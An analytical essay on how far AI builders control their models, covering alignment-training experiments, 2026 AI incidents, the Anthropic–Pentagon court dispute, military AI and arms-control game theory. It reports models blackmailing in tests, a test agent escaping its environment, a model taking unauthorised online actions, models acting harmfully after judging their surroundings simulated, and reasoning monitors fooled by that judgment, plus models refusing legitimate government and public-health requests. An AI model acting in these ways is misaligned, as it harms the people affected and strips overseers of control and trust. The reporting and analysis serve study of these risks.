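They then tried training on chats in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round supervision, and the model gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The chats also improved the model's behaviour more in a wider automated audit. Examples close to the tests had raised test scores without reducing misbehaviour on such audits, so a builder who relied on them could have wrongly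 concluded that the model behaved better in general.

It also helped to train the model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories and documents did not need to describe the situations in the tests.

This is good evidence for what the tool view says about builders. Anthropic wanted a certain character, wrote down the reasons for it, and got better behaviour in situations unlike those in the training. But the result depended on details that few people would have guessed. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started.

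These experiments also tested older models in fictional situations. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that broader change is possible, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers can't yet count on it.

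### Are these ordinary engineering faults?

Bridges and payroll programs have also done things their builders never wanted, and engineers have found the causes and fixed them. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar, who works at the security company Sophos, applies this thinking to the 2026 incidents. A week earlier, he had written about an OpenAI test agent that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called that escape a failure of containment, to which decades-old security principles still applied, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents.

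Calling misalignment a fault means admitting that a system can do something its builders didn't intend. It supports only the more modest claim that builders can get what they want after enough testing and repair. That claim depends on whether they can find the cause, fix it and check that the fix has worked.

The health software meets all three criteria. Its target caused the bias, changing the target removed most of it, and anyone with the medical records could check this.

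McKerchar's argument also explains much of what happened in the Claude incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three that Anthropic studied in depth. But a containment failure can't explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

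Anthropic also did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Such reasoning has become less common in newer Claude models, and the company has some evidence that extra alignment training helped. But developers still lack good ways to trace a habit to the training that produced it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a question still discussed mostly in qualitative terms.

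Checking whether a repair has worked is even harder. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that misalignment this severe was present. It has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is unclear what the newer models would do on the real internet, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did reliably catch the behaviour.

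So the comparison with ordinary engineering holds for containment but is much weaker for the models' habits. Builders are making those habits rarer, but partly by trial and error. A fix can also remove the warning signs without removing the fault, as happened in Google's training run.

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples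 left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. A low risk in July 2026 is little reassurance about later models unless builders get better at instilling the habits they want and checking that they have succeeded.

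## Can builders decide how a general-purpose model is used?

A builder trains a general-purpose model for a wide range of uses, and customers adapt it to particular tasks. A hospital might use one to summarise patients' notes, and a spy agency might use the same one to summarise intercepted phone calls. So a model can behave exactly as its builder intended and still serve purposes the builder would reject. A builder can try to prevent this by setting contract terms, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and withdrawing the model.

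### What each method can stop

The clearest public account of how these methods work comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic filed in March 2026 against the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

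Contract terms are the simplest way for builders to control how a model is used. Customers accept a usage policy that forbids certain purposes, and the builder can stop supplying anyone who breaks it. This restrains customers who keep their word or fear discovery, but it does little to stop those who break the policy in secret. Lin described the policy for Claude on military systems as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the military was using the model.

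Training a model to refuse certain requests works even when the builder isn't monitoring its use. But a request often reveals little about its purpose. Someone who asks a model to match names across two lists might be looking for flood victims or for protesters. A user can also split a forbidden job into steps that each look innocent. Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

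Monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss. On commercial Claude, separate safeguards look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. But they have to scan the customer's requests, and a customer with secrets is unlikely to let a supplier see the results. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the monitor records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything.

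A builder that runs a model on servers it controls can also cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and developers in India lost them overnight. So any government that can order a builder to withdraw a model also has power over who can use it. A builder cannot withdraw a copy that already runs on the customer's systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had deployed it.

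How much control a builder keeps therefore depends on where the model runs.

| Method | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Apply, and Anthropic can look for breaches | Apply, but Anthropic can't see breaches | A licence, which anonymous users can ignore |
| Trained refusals | Built in | Built in, but tailored to government work | Last until someone trains them away |
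| Monitoring | Can block some requests | Records scores that Anthropic can't see | None, unless the user adds it |
| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Anthropic can only decline to supply the next model | Impossible |

Once a builder publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the builder can't see their requests or close their accounts. Skilled users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Only limits on what the model is able to do are sure to last after publication. Moonshot tried to set such a limit for Kimi K3.1 Pro but only partly succeeded.

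Publishing weights also has an advantage for anyone worried about domination, because a builder who keeps enough control to block bad uses can also block good ones. If the Indian developers had downloaded an open-weight model, no American official could have taken it away from them.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Like Moonshot, Anthropic could not easily separate the ability to repair flaws from the ability to exploit them, but it could give defenders a head start.

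That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic now limited what users could ask such a model, through safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker one, instead of limiting who could use it.

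It is hard to know how many attacks the delay prevented, since an attack that never happens leaves no trace. Limiting access also did not determine what the chosen users would do with the model. Anthropic later gave government partners access to Mythos, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency was among those that began deploying it. The agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Anthropic had to trust the agency, much as it trusts any customer whose work it can't see.

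### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

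In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a law that lets officials read public posts mattered less when nobody could read all of them.

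Only the first reason weakens as models improve. The second conflicts directly with the Pentagon's demand, since a surveillance programme can be lawful just because the law is out of date.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

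Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade companies that do business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called the company an unacceptable threat. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

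### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws those forces must obey, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under a contract for all lawful uses, the law sets the limits, and officers don't also have to consult a supplier's policy.

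Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier selling the military something vital and then reserving control over lawful uses of it, since commanders can't be certain it will work when they need it.

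In his memo, Michael worried that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the military would be depending on a "black box" whose maker was hostile. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a barred use, which no commander under attack would want to do.

One incident had increased his distrust. After the operation in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the questioning raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and before the label Amodei had told the Pentagon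 that the company did not object to that use.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice, but the Pentagon would have conceded that a supplier may set them.

The democratic argument is right that a company should not command an army. An AI company that could switch off a country's defences would hold the kind of unchecked power that makes domination possible. But Anthropic had stated its limits in advance, and the Pentagon could have switched to another supplier, with help that Amodei repeatedly offered.

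"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when much of the work is secret, because officials then judge the legality of their own actions and outsiders seldom find out. Congress could address both sides' concerns by voting on these two uses, since elected representatives would then make the decision and it would bind every supplier.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. Its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic, for which it cited the company's behaviour in the press.

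Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label did not fit the first law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and that this law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

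The victory was narrower for builders than it may look. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Anthropic in court, Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. Her ruling protects a builder's right to criticize the Pentagon more clearly than its right to limit how the Pentagon uses its models.

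The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the second law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. In April it had refused to suspend the label while the case went on, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at a hearing that the model was "still unpredictable".

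On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever the motive. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but they answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions for ever.

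The majority also found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users had requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. It held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

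This finding is the best evidence for the Pentagon's practical worry, because it doesn't depend on distrusting Anthropic. A model trained to refuse can refuse at the wrong moment even if its builder wants it to help. But the dispute was over two contract terms, and a contract term can't stop a model mid-task. In the CDC case, the refusals came from a model for the general public, and Lin found no sign that the agency blamed Anthropic or disliked its solution. The military also tested each new Claude model before using it, which would catch some unwanted refusals, though probably not the rare ones that matter most in a crisis.

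In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage". She took it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is a serious objection to the majority's reading, because every major builder trains its models and so could "manipulate" them in that sense.

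Both courts could be right about the labels because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for criticism, while the appeals majority thought it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases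 since 2018.

### Google and OpenAI

Google once had a broader limit than Anthropic's. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company let that contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it announced an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified work.

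Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tried to stop that agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes writing to the chief executive and taking his case to Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior scientists. He had also written red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. By his account, nobody at Google evaluated them. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still signed with the Pentagon.

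Sofia Liguori is more like the engineer who wants to build rescue robots. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI to route power through the electricity grid more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned of its contract to supply Israel's military. She used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, and she resigned in October.

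In her resignation letter, Liguori wrote that AI that decarbonises grids and benefits humanity was part of a "fantasy world", and not the kind of general-purpose AI that companies were racing to build. Nothing in Biddle's account suggests that the military used her grid software. Her software may well have been used only as she intended, but her work on it did not influence which customers her employer sold its general-purpose models to. The tool view's prediction is more plausible for engineers who build specialised systems than for those who help build general-purpose models.

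The two resignations did not undo Google's agreement. The 2018 protest achieved more, probably because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than thousands. Its success lasted less than seven years. The boycott of KAIST, which came from outside the institution, won only a narrow promise.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though as a rival he was not a neutral judge. In September, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that clause.

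Such a clause would matter more than the dispute over contract terms. On a classified system, trained refusals are the builder's only limit that works without the customer's cooperation. The tasks Claude had refused gave the Pentagon an understandable reason to want fewer refusals. But a model that rarely refuses lawful orders will also rarely refuse unlawful ones, unless it can tell the two apart.

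### Did Anthropic's refusal change more than the supplier?

By June the Pentagon was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, and he expected to move the rest by the end of that month. Hegseth had allowed up to six months of continued use of Claude, so Anthropic's refusal probably never left the military without a model.

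While the work is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the refusal prevented either of the barred uses. If the Pentagon never intended them, Anthropic's limits had nothing to prevent. If it did intend them, or later decides to pursue them, it can now ask a different supplier. Anthropic kept its own model out of work it objected to, which may be reason enough to refuse, but this doesn't show that the refusal spared anyone from surveillance.

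The dispute may have left builders with less control. Anthropic told the court that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which could deter competitors from setting similar limits. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The administration might have issued the memo without the dispute, but the rule addresses Michael's fear about Anthropic and applies to every supplier. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Henderson, the dispute could instead leave builders with more control, because they could then set limits openly without risking a label under the 2018 act.

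As Constantin notes, the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

The government treated Mythos differently. On 17 April, while the label was still in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin found it hard to reconcile the talks with a genuine fear of sabotage. Anthropic had more influence over who used Mythos than over how the military used Claude, probably because the Pentagon had substitutes for Claude and no one else offered a model equal to Mythos. Norbert Wiener's leverage in 1947 also depended on whether substitutes were available. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend suggests that such an advantage does not last long.

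## Do war and competition turn AI into a weapon whatever its builders want?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other companies were ready to supply their models. The best argument for the inevitability claim applies the same reasoning to whole states:

1. An AI system general enough to be very useful in civilian life is also useful in war.
2. A state that arms such a system gains an advantage over rivals that don't.
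3. A state that abstains loses ground, and has to copy its rivals or give way to them.
4. The armed form therefore spreads to every state that can afford it.

According to this argument, armed AI would spread even if every engineer wanted to build rescue robots and every government preferred a world without armed AI. The first step holds for much of AI, since software that finds people in rubble can also find soldiers in a trench. The next two steps are harder to judge because they depend on how much an armed system helps and how dangerous it is to go without one, and both vary a lot from weapon to weapon.

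### Selection by competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's work, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the view, based on a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism.

War and competition act on technology roughly as natural selection acts on species. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some of these make a society richer or stronger in war, and it then conquers its neighbours, outsells them or gives them a reason to imitate it. Over time, most of the technologies in use are ones that help their owners compete, whatever their inventors intended.

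Dafoe thought that whether determinism is true depends above all on the scale at which we look. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will find people making real choices, but over a century the great powers ended up with much the same weapons.

The pressure to arm also depends on rivals who pose a real threat. Japan had many guns in the late sixteenth century, but under the Tokugawa shoguns it faced little danger from abroad and let its gun-making dwindle for more than two centuries. Historians disagree about how far gun-making declined. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation. Defenders of the inevitability claim can cite this rearmament, though critics can reply that the pressure to arm stayed weak for more than two centuries before it.

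### A two-state arms race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to arm their AI. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

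Now suppose that each state can check on the other. Each restrains unless it catches its rival arming, and then it arms too. Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. A state that cheats gets 2 if its rival catches it and 4 if not:

**payoff from cheating = 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p**

Restraint pays 3, so cheating is the worse choice whenever *p* is more than one half. If each state catches 80% of cheats, the table becomes:

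| | B restrains unless it catches A arming | B arms |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A restrains unless it catches B arming** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| **A arms** | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Each government now does best to show restraint if the other does. If the other arms, it still does best to arm too, because arming has a payoff of 2 and restraint only 1.8. Verification therefore makes a stable agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, and two governments that expect each other to arm can stay armed even with good inspectors.

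If being the only armed state were worth 10 instead of 4, each side would have to catch more than 87.5% of cheats for restraint to be the better choice. So the more decisive governments believe AI to be, the more reliably their inspectors need to catch cheating.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached such an agreement in 1987, when they banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 in all. Restraint lasted about three decades and ended much as the second table would lead us to expect. In 2019 the United States withdrew after concluding that Russia had built a missile that the treaty forbade.

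AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could count data centres or specialised chips, but most of these also do civilian work.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence for the argument. Both armies hung grenades from small camera drones made for hobbyists and fitted explosives to racing drones.

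In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. This had little visible effect on the fighting. Both armies kept getting DJI drones through resellers and volunteers, and by 2024 Ukraine was also making more than a million small attack drones a year, many from the same kinds of parts.

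Most of these drones needed a pilot and little or no AI. Competition began to change that, because each army learned to jam the other's radio links. One response was software that locks on to a target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has lost contact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in 2025 that such autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army under attack would find it hard to give up that improvement.

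Jamming also led Russia, and then Ukraine, to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam and which leave the pilot in control until impact. Autonomy and cables both helped drones get past jamming, so even intense competition can leave a choice between more and less autonomous weapons, though it left hardly any choice about whether to arm drones.

### Choosing targets

Armies also use AI to decide whom or what to attack. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used in Gaza. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants.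 It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

The American military's best-known system of this kind grew out of the drone-footage project that Google abandoned in 2018 after its employees protested. Other contractors carried on the work without Google. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the project's software had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions.

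Neither system is an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides whether to attack. But if the officers' account of Lavender is right, that person's judgment could count for very little, because someone who approves a name in 20 seconds can hardly do more than trust the list.

### When rivals copy the model

A builder might refuse to serve armies or rival states to avoid all this, but distillation makes such a refusal less effective. Developers distill a powerful model by asking it questions and training their own model on its answers. Companies often use this technique to make smaller versions of their own models.

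In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies got around American firms' regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and their teams shared premium subscriptions. The agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate, but they accuse the Chinese companies of breaking their suppliers' terms and making copying the core of their strategy.

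Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, rejected the charge. She urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. She said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Two months earlier, China's commerce ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

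Some Chinese developers have published papers about using American models in this way, so there is little doubt that it happens. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train one of Alibaba's models. At a private meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

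It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason those models have caught up. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and model design. Some details in the American advisory also can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's finer claims, though it doesn't refute the main charge.

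AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defence. Neither company had chosen the Chinese military as a customer, and both companies' terms restrict using a model's output to build competitors. A military can therefore use a builder's model to train its own systems even if the builder refuses to supply it.

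A distilled model usually has only some of the original's abilities, and its makers still need a lot of computing power, so refusing to sell can at least slow a rival down. Copying might also make restraint more attractive. In the first payoff table, A is tempted to arm because it hopes to be the only armed state. If B could copy A's weapon within months, A's payoff would soon fall to 2, and A might prefer an agreement worth 3.

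The American government has not followed that reasoning. It tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the two countries' presidents met in November. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Weapons that states gave up

If competition forced states to arm every useful technology, bans on weapons would always fail. Some have failed. In 1899 the great powers agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Most of them declined to renew it on binding terms, and in the First World War they bombed one another's cities from the air.

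The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or keep germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The first payoff table predicts this sort of cheating where nobody can check.

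The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and did not return to them when it came to suspect the Soviet Union of making them. The table does not predict this. Abstaining put the country at little disadvantage, since germ weapons are unpredictable and it had nuclear ones. The third step of the inevitability argument failed in this case, because a rival armed itself and the state that abstained was not forced to follow.

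The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and almost every state has joined it. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. States have still broken the rules. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Britain blames Russia for the nerve agent released in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. None of these violations set off a general return to chemical warfare.

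The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the nearest precedent for banning a weapon early. That year a Chinese company was marketing one such laser and the American army was developing another. In October, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its project the same month. Nobody has confirmed the use of such a weapon in battle since. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they can still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people.

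These bans have probably worked in large part because armies lost little by giving up the weapons. Soldiers can wear masks against gas, wind can blow it back, and an army that blinds its enemies could as easily shoot them. Disgust also helped, since most people regard poison and deliberate blinding as especially cruel. AI that makes a drone several times more likely to hit its target is much harder to give up, and many soldiers see it as an ordinary improvement.

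A weapons ban can weaken when the threat returns, as the ban on landmines did. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion and Russia was free to use mines. Their decision fits Dafoe's mechanism, but the great majority of members stayed, including many with no hostile neighbour.

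### A night in Geneva

States have discussed banning autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. More than 100 states were pushing for a new law at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report.

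*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting almost hour by hour. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, objections from the United States and Russia had filled the text with alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". During the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then the commitment to a binding result. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

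Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal force remain undecided.

This is poor evidence for restraint, since two of the strongest military powers declined to be bound. It also only partly supports the inevitability claim, because most states, unlike those in the first payoff table, wanted a binding rule even though a rival might arm first. Many of them may have little hope of winning an arms race and so lose little by forbidding it. They could now write a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless those countries joined.

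### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with the technology, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

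The broader version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target, while the narrower one would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. Both would allow an officer to approve a computer's suggestion in 20 seconds.

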